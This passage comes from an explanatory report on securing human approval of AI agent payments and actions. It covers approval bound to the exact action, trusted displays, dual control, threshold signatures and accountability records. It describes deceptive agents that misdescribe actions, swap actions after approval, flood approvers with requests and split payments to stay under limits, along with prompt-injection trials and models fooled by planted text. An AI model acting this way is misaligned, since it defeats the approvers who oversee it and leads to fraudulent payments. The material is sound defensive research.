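| Before the gateway writes the record | The wrong number | The approval is valid for the wrong account unless the manager notices |
| On the way to the gateway, while a tampered screen hides the change | The right number | The approval is valid for the wrong account, and the manager can't notice |
| After the manager approves | The right number | The digests differ, and the gateway refuses to pay |

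Binding handles only the last case. If the number was wrong from the start, the screen has to show that the account is new, and the manager has to check it. If the screen itself is false, the manager needs a trusted display.

An approval link can use the same procedure without the passkey. The server would store the digest beside the link's secret and compare it again before paying. A changed digit would stop the payment, but the company would still not know who clicked.

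ASU makes substitution even harder by always running its stored copy of the call. If the agent resends the arguments and they differ, the gateway returns an error and runs nothing. The agent must also have no other way to pay. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a related design called SUDP, in which a separate custodian holds the credentials and runs an operation only if it matches what the user approved.

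An approval tied to the exact action can still go out of date. Zhou and Zhang point out that if an operation is delayed, the conditions under which someone approved it may no longer hold. Besides an expiry time, the company needs a way to cancel approvals for actions that haven't run yet.

### How ten agent runtimes handle approval

Kodathala and colleagues examined ten runtimes, the software that runs agents and pauses them for approval. They tested nine and read the code of the tenth, OpenClaw. Two runtimes offered more than one approval mechanism and one offered none, so the results are given for each mechanism rather than each runtime.

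For eight mechanisms, the researchers could measure whether an approval was bound to the exact action. Three passed, including the one in OpenAI's agent software, which rejects a resumed run if the arguments have changed. Google's partly passed because it resisted false confirmations but not someone who could write to its stored sessions. The other four, from LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI, allowed the action to change after approval, although the researchers rated CrewAI's problem as minor.

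Five mechanisms also allowed an approval to be reused. They would run the approved call a second time if someone restored an earlier saved state of the run, which a company could trigger by accident while recovering from a crash. The researchers could test seven mechanisms for a limit on how many approvals an agent could request in one run, and none had one.

These results apply to particular versions from autumn 2026, used as their documentation describes. A careful developer can fix several of the problems. The tests didn't cover the commercial coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Cursor. Still, a developer who adds an approval gate with one line of code shouldn't assume that it ties the approval to the exact action the person saw.

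### What binding stopped in the trials

The researchers then compared ASU with other approval designs in 27,108 scripted trials. In each trial, one program played a hostile agent that used a single fixed technique, and another played the approver. The simulated approvers ranged from one that compared every detail to one that approved 30% of requests without reading them. The researchers judged success by a mock ledger of what had happened and ignored what the agent reported.

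They also used AgentDojo, a published set of agent tasks that include outside text meant to divert the agent. They paired ordinary tasks with harmful instructions in 609 combinations and had the agent describe the harmful action as the one the user wanted.

| Situation | Attack success with a weaker design | Attack success with ASU |
|---|---|---|
| The action changes after approval, or the agent reuses the approval | 1.00 if the approval isn't bound to the action | 0.00 |
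| The agent misdescribes the action to an approver who compares it with the task | 0.54 if the approver sees only the agent's description | 0.03 |
| The agent misdescribes the action to an approver who believes the agent | 0.54 if the approver sees only the agent's description | 0.54, or 0.05 without the agent's description |
| The agent floods the approver with requests | 1.00 without limits on requests | 0.45 to 0.60 |

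The result in the first row is almost a matter of logic, since a substituted action can't run if the gateway refuses any action that doesn't match the approval. The trials therefore mainly show that ASU's code does what its designers intended. The designers also checked the design with Tamarin, a program that proves properties of security protocols, and it confirmed that an approval works only once and only for its own action. The proof that the human approved that action rests on three assumptions: the person decides from the real details and not the agent's description, only the device's owner can enroll its first key, and the page shows the action that the device is signing.

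ASU's screen shows the action's real arguments and puts the agent's explanation in a box marked as untrusted. When the agent misdescribed the action, seeing the real arguments made no difference for a simulated approver who trusted the explanation anyway. This supports Holloran's advice not to rely on the agent's own account, and suggests leaving that account off the screen.

A screen showing only the payee and amount, as in classic payment authentication, also let through more attacks than the full screen (20% versus 6%) when the agent described its actions honestly and the approver sometimes missed details. For an email, those two fields omit the message and possibly one of the recipients.

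### Would a person notice?

No people took part in these trials, and the researchers chose the error rates for their simulated approvers. They also tested 15 language models as approvers, since some companies already let a model make these decisions. The models refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's description and 98% when they saw the real details. In one test, the agent added a recipient to an email and left that out of its description. All 15 models approved the email when they saw only the description, and all refused when they saw both addresses.

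The fuller screen also made the models refuse 16% of harmless requests. Most of these refusals happened because the test used placeholder text in place of real messages. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%.

People may do worse than the models. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) reports two studies of how people respond when a cryptocurrency wallet asks for a signature. Most participants looked at the amount, the recipient's address and whether the layout was familiar, but overlooked details such as when the permission would expire. Some described the data as "developer code." Even experienced users relied on brands they recognized and often misjudged deceptive requests. The finance manager could therefore see an accurate screen and still not understand it. The paper's prototype replaces raw data with relationships that people can reason about, much like Holloran's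 plain line about consequences.

Flooding also succeeds by exploiting the approver's mistakes, and binding can't prevent it because each false request is accurately bound to a harmful action. ASU allows one waiting request per session and locks the agent out after three refusals. Suppose the approver misses a harmful request one time in five. The chance of at least one mistake before the third refusal is

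1 − 0.8³ = 0.488,

which falls within the range that Kodathala and colleagues found. Limits reduce the number of chances the agent gets but don't make the approver any better at spotting a bad request.

Requiring approval also can't stop an action that the company's rules allow without approval. In another scenario, an agent split a $500 payment into ten payments of $50, each too small to need approval. This tactic worked every time until the researchers limited the total over a period of time, which blocked it every time. European payment rules address the same risk. Banks that skip authentication for small online payments must still track either the running total of those payments or the number made in a row.

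### Does a second device help?

One of the paper's negative results seems to contradict Breckenridge and colleagues' proof that a secure approval needs a trusted entity outside the agent's control. Kodathala and colleagues compared ASU's phone with a confirmation screen on the same computer as the agent. The outcomes were identical in all the AgentDojo tests and in 137 of 140 comparisons from the scripted trials. The other three differed because only ASU offered an option to "allow similar" requests, which helped one simulated approver and hurt the careless one, who sometimes accepted a standing permission without reading it.

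The two papers make different assumptions about what the agent controls:

| | Scripted trials | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| The agent controls | Its own requests and descriptions | The whole computer, including the screen and every message that passes through it |
| A confirmation screen on that computer | Always shows the real action, and the agent can't press its buttons | Can show anything the agent likes, and the agent can answer it |
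| Value of a separate device | No measurable benefit | Essential, unless the computer contains secure hardware that the agent can't control |

The trials let the agent lie but never let it tamper with the confirmation screen. The screen therefore already served as the trusted entity, and a phone gave the company a second one it didn't need. Kodathala and colleagues recognize this. Their definition of a hostile agent includes the computer it runs on, so the trials tested a weaker opponent than their design is meant to resist. The proof implies that an agent that controlled the screen and its buttons could get past the on-computer confirmation every time.

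The null result is still useful, because many agents have no such control. If the invoice agent runs on a company server and no agent can use the manager's laptop, the laptop is already a separate device, and an ordinary approval page on it may be enough. If the manager also has a personal agent that operates the laptop, that agent can reach the same page. Moving the approval to a phone won't help if the agent can use the phone too.

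In *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), the browser itself draws the approval screen, so a hostile web page can't cover or restyle it. The screen also shows where each detail came from, so the user can tell if an account number came from a web page instead of from them. This should work well against a deceptive page, but not against an agent that controls the browser.

### Which devices can show and approve an action safely?

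Breckenridge and colleagues examined common devices to see which could serve as the trusted entity. A device needs a way to show the action that the agent can't fake, a way for the person to answer that the agent can't imitate, and a key that the service can verify. Strength in one of these can sometimes make up for a weakness in another, but most devices still fail:

| Device | Screen | Input | Key | Protects against the agent? |
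|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emailed or texted code | The agent may read or imitate the message | The person types the code into the computer | None | No |
| Authenticator app with six-digit codes | Doesn't show the action | The person types the code into the computer | A secret that the computer displays during setup | No |
| Phone app with approval prompts, such as Duo | Shows the action | Fingerprint or face check | The service can't verify where it is | No |
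| Security key without a screen | None | Touch | Verifiable, and nobody can copy it | No |
| Bank card reader | Its own | Its own keypad | Inside a card that the bank issued | Yes, if the owner is honest |
| Wultra Talisman, a security key with a screen | Its own | Its own keypad | Verifiable, and nobody can copy it | Yes |
| Ledger hardware wallet with the researchers' app | Its own | Its own buttons or touchscreen | Verifiable, and nobody can copy it | Yes |

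The security key has one of the best keys in the table and fails only because it can't show what it is signing. A bank card reader does better. To approve the $48,000 payment, the manager would insert a bank card into the reader, enter a PIN and type the payment details on the keypad. The card would compute a code from those details, and the manager would type the code into the laptop. An agent that controlled the laptop could see the code but couldn't use it to pay another account.

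The card reader's weakness is that its owner can arrange for the agent to use the card and PIN. The bank could not then tell the agent's approvals from the owner's. The Talisman and the Ledger wallets prevent this by requiring someone to act on the device itself for each approval.

A hardware wallet, a device originally made to hold cryptocurrency keys, protects its owner only if its screen shows the action readably. The lack of a readable display was part of the problem in the 2025 theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Ledger's existing apps don't provide the kind of approval Breckenridge and colleagues need, so the team had to write its own.

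### Countersign and the phone makers

Few finance managers carry a hardware wallet, but nearly all carry a phone. Breckenridge and colleagues therefore built Countersign, a prototype approval app for Android phones and iPhones with a separate version for Ledger wallets. They tested it on a Google Pixel 7, an iPhone 16 Pro Max and a Ledger Flex. On an Android phone, the $48,000 payment would work like this:

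1. When the manager enrolls the phone, its secure hardware creates a signing key that nobody can export. A certificate that traces back to Google confirms where the key is and that each use requires a fingerprint or face check.
2. The payments service sends the payment details to Countersign, which displays them. The app blocks other apps from drawing over its screen.
3. The manager reads the details and touches the fingerprint sensor. The phone signs the exact text on the screen.
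4. Countersign gets a fresh statement from Google that the app is genuine and the phone's operating system is unmodified. It sends this to the payments service with the signature.
5. The payments service checks everything and pays.

Countersign requires a fingerprint because an agent can press buttons on a phone's touchscreen through the accessibility features that help disabled people use apps. The fingerprint sensor sends its readings directly to the secure hardware, so software can't imitate a touch on the sensor. An agent may be able to read the payment details through these features, but it can't approve the payment.

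Ordinary approval apps already use many of these parts. They fall short partly because they typically sign a request number rather than the text on the screen. They also often accept a weaker fallback, such as a text message. Countersign has no fallback and no way to recover a key, so a manager who loses the phone has to enroll a new one.

The payments service has to trust Google or Apple as well as the manager. If Google's servers are down, the app can't get the statement it needs for an approval. The statement describes the phone only at the time of the check, so it may miss a later break-in.

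The iPhone version requires more trust because Apple confirms that the app is genuine, but not that the phone's operating system is unmodified. The service also can't independently verify that the app requires a fingerprint or face check for each signature. The Ledger version avoids both problems because the wallet's secure chip runs the app and checks the buttons or touchscreen, but the manager has to carry another device.

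Phones could offer stronger proof of what the person saw, and some once did. *How many FIDO protocols are needed?* (2021) describes an older login standard in which the device shows the transaction and signs it, and the server compares the hash with its own copy. Android's Protected Confirmation feature used secure hardware to draw the approval screen and sign what it displayed. Google dropped it because few apps used it and it was expensive to maintain. Without it, the secure hardware can confirm that the manager's finger touched the sensor, but not that the screen showed $48,000.

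## When does requiring a second person help?

The finance manager may overlook a wrong account number or collude with the account's owner, even on a screen that no agent can alter. Dual control requires a second person to approve as well, which protects against a dishonest insider, a stolen credential or a mistake.

The best-known two-person rule comes from nuclear weapons handling, where two people must be present whenever one insider could cause a catastrophe. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) reports that Russia's nuclear weapons guards use a three-person rule. In business banking, one employee commonly enters a payment and another releases it. If a company replaces the employee who enters payments with an agent, only one person still sees each payment, and the company may not notice the change.

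For computer systems, the standard reference is the dual authorization control in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. The control, as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, has an organization list its sensitive commands, which the system runs only after two authorized people approve. NIST suggests rotating the people who approve to reduce the risk of collusion. It also asks organizations to consider the risk of waiting for a second person when safety depends on an immediate response. An engineer should be able to stop a faulty agent without a second person's approval.

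The rule assumes that two people are much less likely to collude than one is to misbehave alone, as a Missouri state government standard, *Separation of Duties*, puts it. The second approver protects against each danger in a different way, and each protection can fail:

| Danger | What the second approver adds | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest insider | The insider has to win over someone else | The two collude, or a junior employee signs whatever the boss sends |
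| Stolen credential | The thief needs two credentials | One help desk can be talked into resetting both |
| Honest mistake | Someone else may notice it | Both people rely on the same wrong information |

### The AI Act's two-person rule

The EU's AI Act requires at least two people to verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as software that picks out faces in camera footage, before anyone acts on it. Under *Article 14*, each person must verify the match separately and have the necessary competence, training and authority. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

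The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the start date at December 2, 2027. A system already on the market by then must comply only if its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 regardless.

The AI Act's Recital 73, which explains the two-person rule, allows both people to work for the same organization and one of them to be the system's operator. It adds that an automatic log of their separate checks could be enough. Such a log can show that two people confirmed a match, but not whether the second looked at the faces or just agreed with the first.

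### How much a second reviewer catches

Suppose each of two reviewers misses a bad request 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss the same request is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

Now suppose that 30% of those misses have a shared cause, such as an approval page that omits the date on which the supplier's bank details changed. A shared cause makes both reviewers miss at once, and it accounts for 3 of the 10 percentage points. The other 7 points are still independent, so the chance that both miss is about

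0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349,

or 3.5%. The second reviewer still catches nearly two-thirds of what the first would have missed. A third reviewer would add very little, because no number of reviewers can bring the result below 3%.

| Share of misses with a common cause | One reviewer misses | Two both miss | Three all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 10% | 3.5% | 3.0% |
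| 50% | 10% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

A company in the 50% row would gain more from fixing the approval page than from hiring a third reviewer. Extra reviewers also block more good requests. If each wrongly refuses 2% of them, two reviewers together refuse about 4%.

### Double-checking in hospitals

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before a patient receives it. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2020 systematic review by Koyama and colleagues that found insufficient evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm. Koyama's team identified only three good-quality studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses did the check.

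*Oncology nurses‘ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications when one nurse checked and 2.12 when two did. The researchers who ran the comparison doubted that this 29% reduction mattered clinically. If the second nurse had independently caught nine in ten of the errors the first missed, the rate would have fallen to about 0.3.

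Other studies are harder to interpret. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses with double-checking, but the study was observational, so the prescriptions that nurses double-checked may have differed from the rest in other ways. *Medication safety in acute care in Australia* describes a hospital that switched from two checkers to one. Staff reported five errors in seven months with two checkers, and four in the same months a year later with one. These are too few errors to detect a difference.

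*Medical error in neonatal units* surveyed 89 units in Italy. Units where a second nurse checked the preparation of only high-alert drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that checked every drug. But units with no second check did not differ significantly from those that checked every drug. Partial checking is unlikely to be worse than none, so the units probably differed in other ways, such as how willing their staff were to report errors.

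The results are weak partly because the second check often doesn't happen. Zhao and colleagues report that nurses did it for between about half and almost all doses. In their own review of 14 studies, nurses skipped it when they were busy or interrupted, when no colleague was free, or when the risk seemed low. Reminders, feedback and barcode-based audits seemed to help, but few studies had tested them.

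Two nurses checking the same drug may not check it independently. The second may be "primed" by hearing the first nurse's answer, and junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague. Researchers often count a check as done because it was recorded, but the record doesn't show how well it was done. Similarly, an approval log with two names on it doesn't show how well either person reviewed the action.

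If the finance manager forwarded the $48,000 request with the words "I've checked this, please approve," a colleague would be more inclined to approve it. The second check would work better if the colleague compared the account number with the supplier's original contract before learning what the manager decided.

The hospital studies looked at honest mistakes, so they are weaker evidence about theft. A thief who has stolen the manager's login must still wait for another person to act, and that person may phone the manager about the payment.

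### Can more checkers make things worse?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Don Norman, a design researcher, summarizes Sagan's three reasons in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004).

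Backups may all fail from the same cause. In one accident, a DC-10 airliner lost all three of its hydraulic lines because they ran through the same part of the fuselage. People may also check less carefully when they know that others are checking too. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem, though this is a guess. Finally, people may take greater risks once they feel safer. For example, a company might raise its agent's payment limit because two people now approve each payment.

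Norman adds that dedicated workers will defeat any control that keeps them from doing their jobs. A manager leaving on vacation might hand a security key and its PIN to the other approver so that suppliers still get paid. One person could then give both approvals.

Shirking can be put into numbers. In Sagan's example, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replied that a proportional reduction was more plausible and that nobody had public data on its size. The table shows how effective the whole force would be under Sagan's assumption and two of Bunn's, if any one guard can stop an attack and the guards succeed or fail independently:

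| Guards | Each added guard subtracts 15 points | Each added guard cuts effectiveness by 15% | Each added guard cuts effectiveness by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Adding a second guard helps in every column, including Sagan's. Like these guards, any one approver can stop a payment. The reviewers in the earlier calculation each have a 10% miss rate, of which 3 percentage points are shared. Shirking would have to raise each one's miss rate to about 29% before two reviewers did no better than one working alone. So shirking is a good reason to require fewer than five approvers, but not to require only one.

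Shared failures are the more serious problem. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security force and found that shared failures could make additional guards counterproductive. Shirking made the force less efficient and worsened the effect of shared failures, while overcompensation did not cause the force to backfire.

Sagan also worried that each new guard might be a traitor. A traitorous second approver is less dangerous than a traitor with a gun, because one approval can't release the money. But the company should still keep its list of eligible approvers short. If any two people on the list can approve a payment, a list of three contains three pairs who could collude, and a list of ten contains 45.

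### Several signers and one false screen

In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. The wallet holding the money required several authorized people to sign each transaction, and the required number signed with their own keys. Their screens showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, but the transaction they signed gave the thieves control of the wallet.

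The signers all relied on the same wallet software to display the transaction, so the thieves could deceive everyone with one false display instead of stealing several keys or bribing several employees. This case matches the last row of the reviewer table, where all misses have a common cause and adding signers makes no difference.

*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) points out that any number of signers will endorse a malicious request if they all trust one compromised approval service. Its proposed design requires every group that can approve a transaction to include an honest participant who verifies it independently. For example, if any two of three people can approve a transaction and only one verifies independently, the other two can approve it without that person, so at least two of the three must verify independently.

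The same paper notes that some transactions move little money but change who can control a wallet later. A company that requires a second approver only for payments over $10,000 will miss these transactions.

For the $48,000 payment, the two approvers should get their information from different places. The finance manager could read the approval page while the company's controller looked up the pending payment in the bank's system on another computer. The controller could then phone the supplier, using a number from an old contract rather than the one on the invoice. A trusted display would help each of them see the real payment, but only the phone call would show whether the supplier had changed banks.

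### Making sure two approvals come from two people

Emailing approval links to two addresses doesn't enforce dual control, because the payments service can verify only that both links were used, not that two people used them. An assistant who reads both mailboxes could open both links, and so could a manager whose colleague had forwarded the second one. An agent with access to both mailboxes could approve its own request twice. Expiry and single use don't help, because one person or agent can still use each link once before it expires.

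The system must therefore verify that the approvers are different people. Schrock (2026), in *Multi-Party Quorum Authorization for High-Risk Agent Actions (EP-QUORUM)*, proposes a way to do this for agents. It is one company's draft, submitted to the organization that develops internet standards, and not an adopted standard. The $48,000 payment would work roughly like this:

1. The company writes a policy that names the eligible approvers and their roles, requires two of them, and sets a time limit between approvals. The default is 15 minutes.
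2. Each approver separately signs a hash of the payment, using their own device with a PIN or biometric check.
3. The payments service checks that both signatures are valid and cover this exact payment, and that both approvers are on the list.
4. It checks that the approvers are two different people, that neither requested the payment, and that they used two different keys.
5. If any check fails, it refuses to pay. One signed refusal from an approver is final.

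The service needs to compare keys as well as names because someone could enroll the same device under two names. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) tested a similar rule with three registered signers. The software rejected the same key used twice in all 1,000 trials and rejected every forged second signature. These trials show that the code can count keys correctly, but they can't show that two people hold the keys, so enrollment has to establish that.

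The company should also have the approvers use separate computers. Breckenridge and colleagues note that an agent can compromise both factors of a two-factor login if both are on the same machine. Likewise, if both approvers sign in on a shared office computer, an agent that controls it can act in both sessions.

Schrock's draft can also require approvals in a fixed order. In earlier versions, each approver signed a hash of the previous approver's request. This didn't prove the order, because someone could prepare all the requests in advance and collect the signatures in reverse. In the September 2026 version, the second approver signs a hash that includes the first approver's completed signature. The second approver therefore can't sign until the first has, but could still sign without reading anything.

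For high-value actions, Schrock recommends showing each approver what the earlier ones decided. This could help expose a compromised system that shows different people different versions of a payment, but it also primes the second approver, as in the hospitals. The gate could instead hide the first decision until the second person has chosen, and automatically compare the records of what each was shown. Schrock acknowledges that extra approvers may leave nobody feeling responsible. The draft suggests recording how long each person took, since someone who approved two seconds after the page opened probably didn't review the action.

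### Threshold signatures

In the design above, the payments service receives two signatures and counts them. A threshold signature scheme enforces the rule cryptographically by dividing one private key among *n* holders so that any *t* of them can together produce a signature, but fewer than *t* cannot. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (Porechna, 2026) describes approval by *t* of *n* parties as the basis of security at companies that store cryptocurrency for others.

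A straight line shows how a secret can be divided. Let the secret be 17, and choose a line that starts at that height, such as y = 17 + 5x. Give three people its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 22, 27 and 32. Two points determine a line, so the first two people can recover the secret:

2 × 22 − 27 = 17.

A line through a single point could start at any height, so a person with only one point learns nothing about the secret. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, like hours on a clock.

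Recovering the key this way would put all of it on one computer, where a thief could copy it. Threshold signatures avoid this by having each holder use their share to compute part of a signature. The parts combine into one signature that anyone can check with the ordinary public key. FROST, a well-known method, needs two rounds of messages between the holders.

Some companies keep the whole key in one secure hardware module, which signs only after checking enough approvals. This is easier to add to existing systems, but *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) points out that the module is then a single point of compromise. Anyone who can make it sign can bypass every approver.

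A threshold signature proves that enough key shares took part, but servers rather than people may hold those shares. *ChainIT Transaction Truth* (2026) distinguishes the officers authorized to approve a payment from the machines that hold the shares. Two officers might approve a transfer that three of five servers then sign. The company needs both the approval and the signatures, because the servers don't assess the supplier and the officers may hold no shares. Schrock similarly warns against presenting a divided key as proof that several people reviewed an action.

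Two recent proposals apply these ideas to agents. *HDP* (2026), a protocol for recording what people have authorized an agent to do, currently takes approvals one after another. Its planned next version would use threshold signatures so that several people could approve in any order. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes having several supervisors approve the actions of robots controlled by language models, and predicts that the supervisors' response time will cause more delay than the cryptography.

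Software outside the agent should enforce the signature threshold. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) tested how AI models respond to signed claims, some of them false. When one signature was enough and an attacker controlled one signer, Claude chose an action based on a false claim 40% of the time. When two signatures were required, the rate was zero if the attacker controlled one signer and 33% if the attacker controlled two. But Nvidia's Nemotron model proposed protected actions in 40% to 50% of trials in several conditions where the attacker couldn't produce a valid proof. A payments service that checked the signatures itself would have refused those actions.

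### Can an AI reviewer be the second approver?

Companies will be tempted to let an AI reviewer give the second approval because it would be quick and never get tired. The AI Act rules this out for biometric matches by requiring two "natural persons," and Schrock's draft requires distinct humans. No such law covers the $48,000 payment, so the company has to decide whether the AI reviewer's mistakes would be independent of the agent's and the finance manager's.

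One experiment suggests that a second reviewer might not help if that reviewer is an AI model. In *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026), two Claude models operated a cryptocurrency wallet and were given text meant to mislead them. Both ignored a fake invoice, but both proposed the same fraudulent deposit. Two AI judges allowed a scripted version of that deposit, while a check against a plain list of permitted addresses blocked it. This single case can't show how often agents and AI reviewers fail together, but text that deceives one model can deceive another.

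The information the reviewer sees matters at least as much. When Kodathala and colleagues showed 15 models only the agent's description of a doctored email, all 15 approved it. Fifteen reviewers were no better than one in that test because they all had the same false information. The company should show its reviewer the actual payment and the supplier's records instead of the agent's explanation.

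An AI reviewer with good information could catch many honest mistakes, perhaps more than a hurried colleague would. It is much weaker against a dishonest insider or a thief with a stolen administrator login, who may be able to change its instructions or switch it off. The company can therefore let the AI reviewer block the $48,000 payment or send it back with questions, but should still require two people to release the money.

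## Who can be held responsible afterwards under each kind of approval?

Suppose the company releases the $48,000, the money reaches a thief, and the finance manager denies having approved the payment. An investigator then has to reconstruct the approval from whatever records the gate kept. Those records might support four separate claims:

1. A person acted, and not an agent or a mail scanner.
2. That person was the finance manager.
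3. The manager knew what they were approving.
4. The manager had the authority to approve it.

Evidence for one claim may be worthless for another. For example, a fingerprint check on the manager's phone supports the first two claims well, but not the third.

Saying that a manager knew what they were approving can mean that the screen showed the right details, that the manager read them, or that the manager understood them. Records can establish only the first. That is often enough to hold the manager responsible, because someone whose job is to check payments is normally responsible for reading an accurate screen. If the screen showed false details, the manager has a real defense.

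The manager's authority doesn't depend on how they approved the action. The investigator needs to know who could approve what on the day of the approval, and a system that stores only its current settings can't show earlier limits. If a company leads outsiders to believe that an employee has authority, the employee's approval may legally bind the company even if its own rules didn't allow it.

### What each kind of record can show

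| Approval | What an investigator could show | What the manager could credibly deny |
|---|---|---|
| Emailed link | The server sent a link to the manager's address, and somebody or something used it | Opening the link at all |
| SSO login | The manager's account logged in at a certain time, and a session on that account approved the payment | Being at the keyboard when the approval went through |
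| Security key | Someone touched the manager's key in response to a request from the approval site | Knowing that the touch would release this payment |
| Signature on a trusted display | The manager's device displayed this payment, and someone confirmed it there | Understanding the payment or, without a fingerprint check, being the one who held the device |

The log of an emailed approval link, such as AgentValet's, records the address that received the link, not the person who opened it. An investigator can look for other traces, such as the network address behind the click or the mailbox's sign-in history. These might point to a stranger in another country, but they won't distinguish the manager from an assistant or agent using the manager's laptop. For the same reason, an honest manager can't prove that they never opened the email.

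An SSO login leaves better evidence if the company keeps the ID token. A site may check the token and then store only a name and a time, which anyone with access to the database could have typed in. The token carries the identity service's signature, which the approval site can't forge. The company should also save the public key needed to check the signature, because identity services replace their keys from time to time.

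Even a saved token shows only that someone logged in. The approval site's log has to connect that login to the $48,000, and whoever runs the site may be able to change the log. In *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, Schrock (2026) calls this the accountability gap.

If the manager approves with a security key, the company's own administrators can't forge the signature. If the key signed a random challenge, the investigator still needs the company's database to show which payment the challenge belonged to. If the site computed the challenge from the payment details, as the ASU gateway does, any details later changed in the database would no longer match the signature. The manager could still claim that the laptop displayed a $90 refund. The people who signed away Bybit's $1.5 billion were in fact shown a different transaction from the one they signed.

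A trusted display removes that explanation. The manager might still have approved under a threat or lent the device to a colleague, and the signature would look the same.

### Weak and strong guarantees

The manager might also blame an agent. Breckenridge and colleagues distinguish two guarantees that determine whether this excuse is believable. Under the weak guarantee, the agent can't approve anything by itself as long as the person uses the device as intended. The strong guarantee holds even if the person tries to let the agent approve for them.

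A bank card reader gives only the weak guarantee, because its owner can let an agent use the card and PIN. If that agent pays the thief, the manager can claim the agent got the PIN without permission, and the bank can't tell whether that is true.

Under the strong guarantee, the bank would know that someone had acted on the device for this payment. A dishonest manager could still approve a harmful payment but couldn't later claim that an agent had hijacked the approval.

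To give this guarantee, the payments service must be able to check that the device's owner cannot hand over control. The guarantee is weak if the owner can export the key, turn off the fingerprint requirement or register a second device for the agent. Many cryptocurrency wallets give their owners a recovery phrase for rebuilding the key after a loss. The owner could also give that phrase to an agent, so Countersign has no key recovery.

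The researchers assume that agents can't physically press a button. They concede that a determined owner could build a machine to do it, but point out that the owner would struggle to convince anyone that an agent had operated it without the owner's knowledge.

### Horton: responsibility in a capability system

A token that works for any holder leaves no record of who used it. Capability researchers Miller, Donnelley and Karp acknowledge in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* that earlier work had not refuted this criticism. Their 2007 protocol, Horton, keeps tokens but gives each party a separate one, so the service can log every use against whoever is responsible for it.

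The paper describes three parties called Alice, Bob and Carol. In the invoice case, Alice could be the finance manager, Bob the company's controller and Carol the payments service. The manager has a token for the approval request but wants the controller to decide:

1. The manager's token leads to a small program at the payments service, called a stub, which carries the manager's label. The service logs everything that arrives through this stub as the manager's doing.
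2. The manager's software asks the service to create a stub for the controller.
3. The service creates one with the controller's label. It returns a sealed package that only the controller's software can open.
4. The manager's software passes the package on to the controller.
5. The controller's software opens the package, which contains a way to contact the service but not yet the token. It sends the service a reply box that only the service can open, and the service uses the box to deliver the token.
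6. The controller approves the payment. The service logs the approval under the controller's label, and the controller's software logs that the service is responsible for carrying it out.

The seal in step 3 keeps the manager from using the new token and letting the controller take the blame. The exchange in step 5 keeps the manager from giving the controller a fake token that appears to come from the payments service. Otherwise, the controller would blame the service for whatever the manager did.

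The manager could skip these steps and share the original token, but the service would then hold the manager responsible for everything the controller did with it. This gives people a reason to delegate openly. A company could try the same rule with emailed links, holding approvers responsible for any use of a link unless they formally hand it over. That would be unfair because scanners and browsers also leak links through no fault of the approver.

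Horton also lets the service cut off one person. If the controller misuses the access, the service can shut down the controller's stub and leave the manager's working.

The label on a stub stands for a cryptographic identity, not a verified person. The manager could have invented "the controller" as a second identity, so Miller and colleagues have the service assign blame to the controller instead of the manager only after establishing that the two are independent. A company would still need a login or an enrollment check to do that.

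Horton's logs are also meant for the parties that keep them. Horton omits non-repudiation by design, so a party can put false entries in its own log. The payments service can use its log to decide whose access to cut off, but an auditor who distrusts the service has no reason to believe the log. Horton refutes the claim that capabilities can't track responsibility, but it doesn't provide the kind of proof that a dispute between companies requires.

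### What a bank has to prove

Payment law mostly determines whether a bank or its customer bears a loss. If the customer is a company, employment law and the company's own policies determine whether it can then hold its finance manager responsible.

The EU's main payments law is still *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), known as PSD2. If a customer denies having authorized a payment, *Article 72 Evidence on authentication and execution of payment transactions* (Better Regulation) requires the bank to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and entered it in the accounts, and that no technical fault affected it. Under the article's second paragraph, the recorded use of a card, code or similar instrument is not necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorized the payment, committed fraud or was grossly negligent. The bank must supply supporting evidence of fraud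 or gross negligence.

A bank may therefore have to refund the money if its only evidence is a log entry showing that someone entered the correct code. Consumers always have this protection, but a business can agree to give it up, so the company with the invoice agent should check whether it did so in its contract.

The Payment Services Regulation, which is due to replace much of PSD2, did not yet apply in early November 2026 because Parliament still had to vote on it. Berryman reports that the chair of Parliament's economic committee said in May she would recommend accepting the text without changes.

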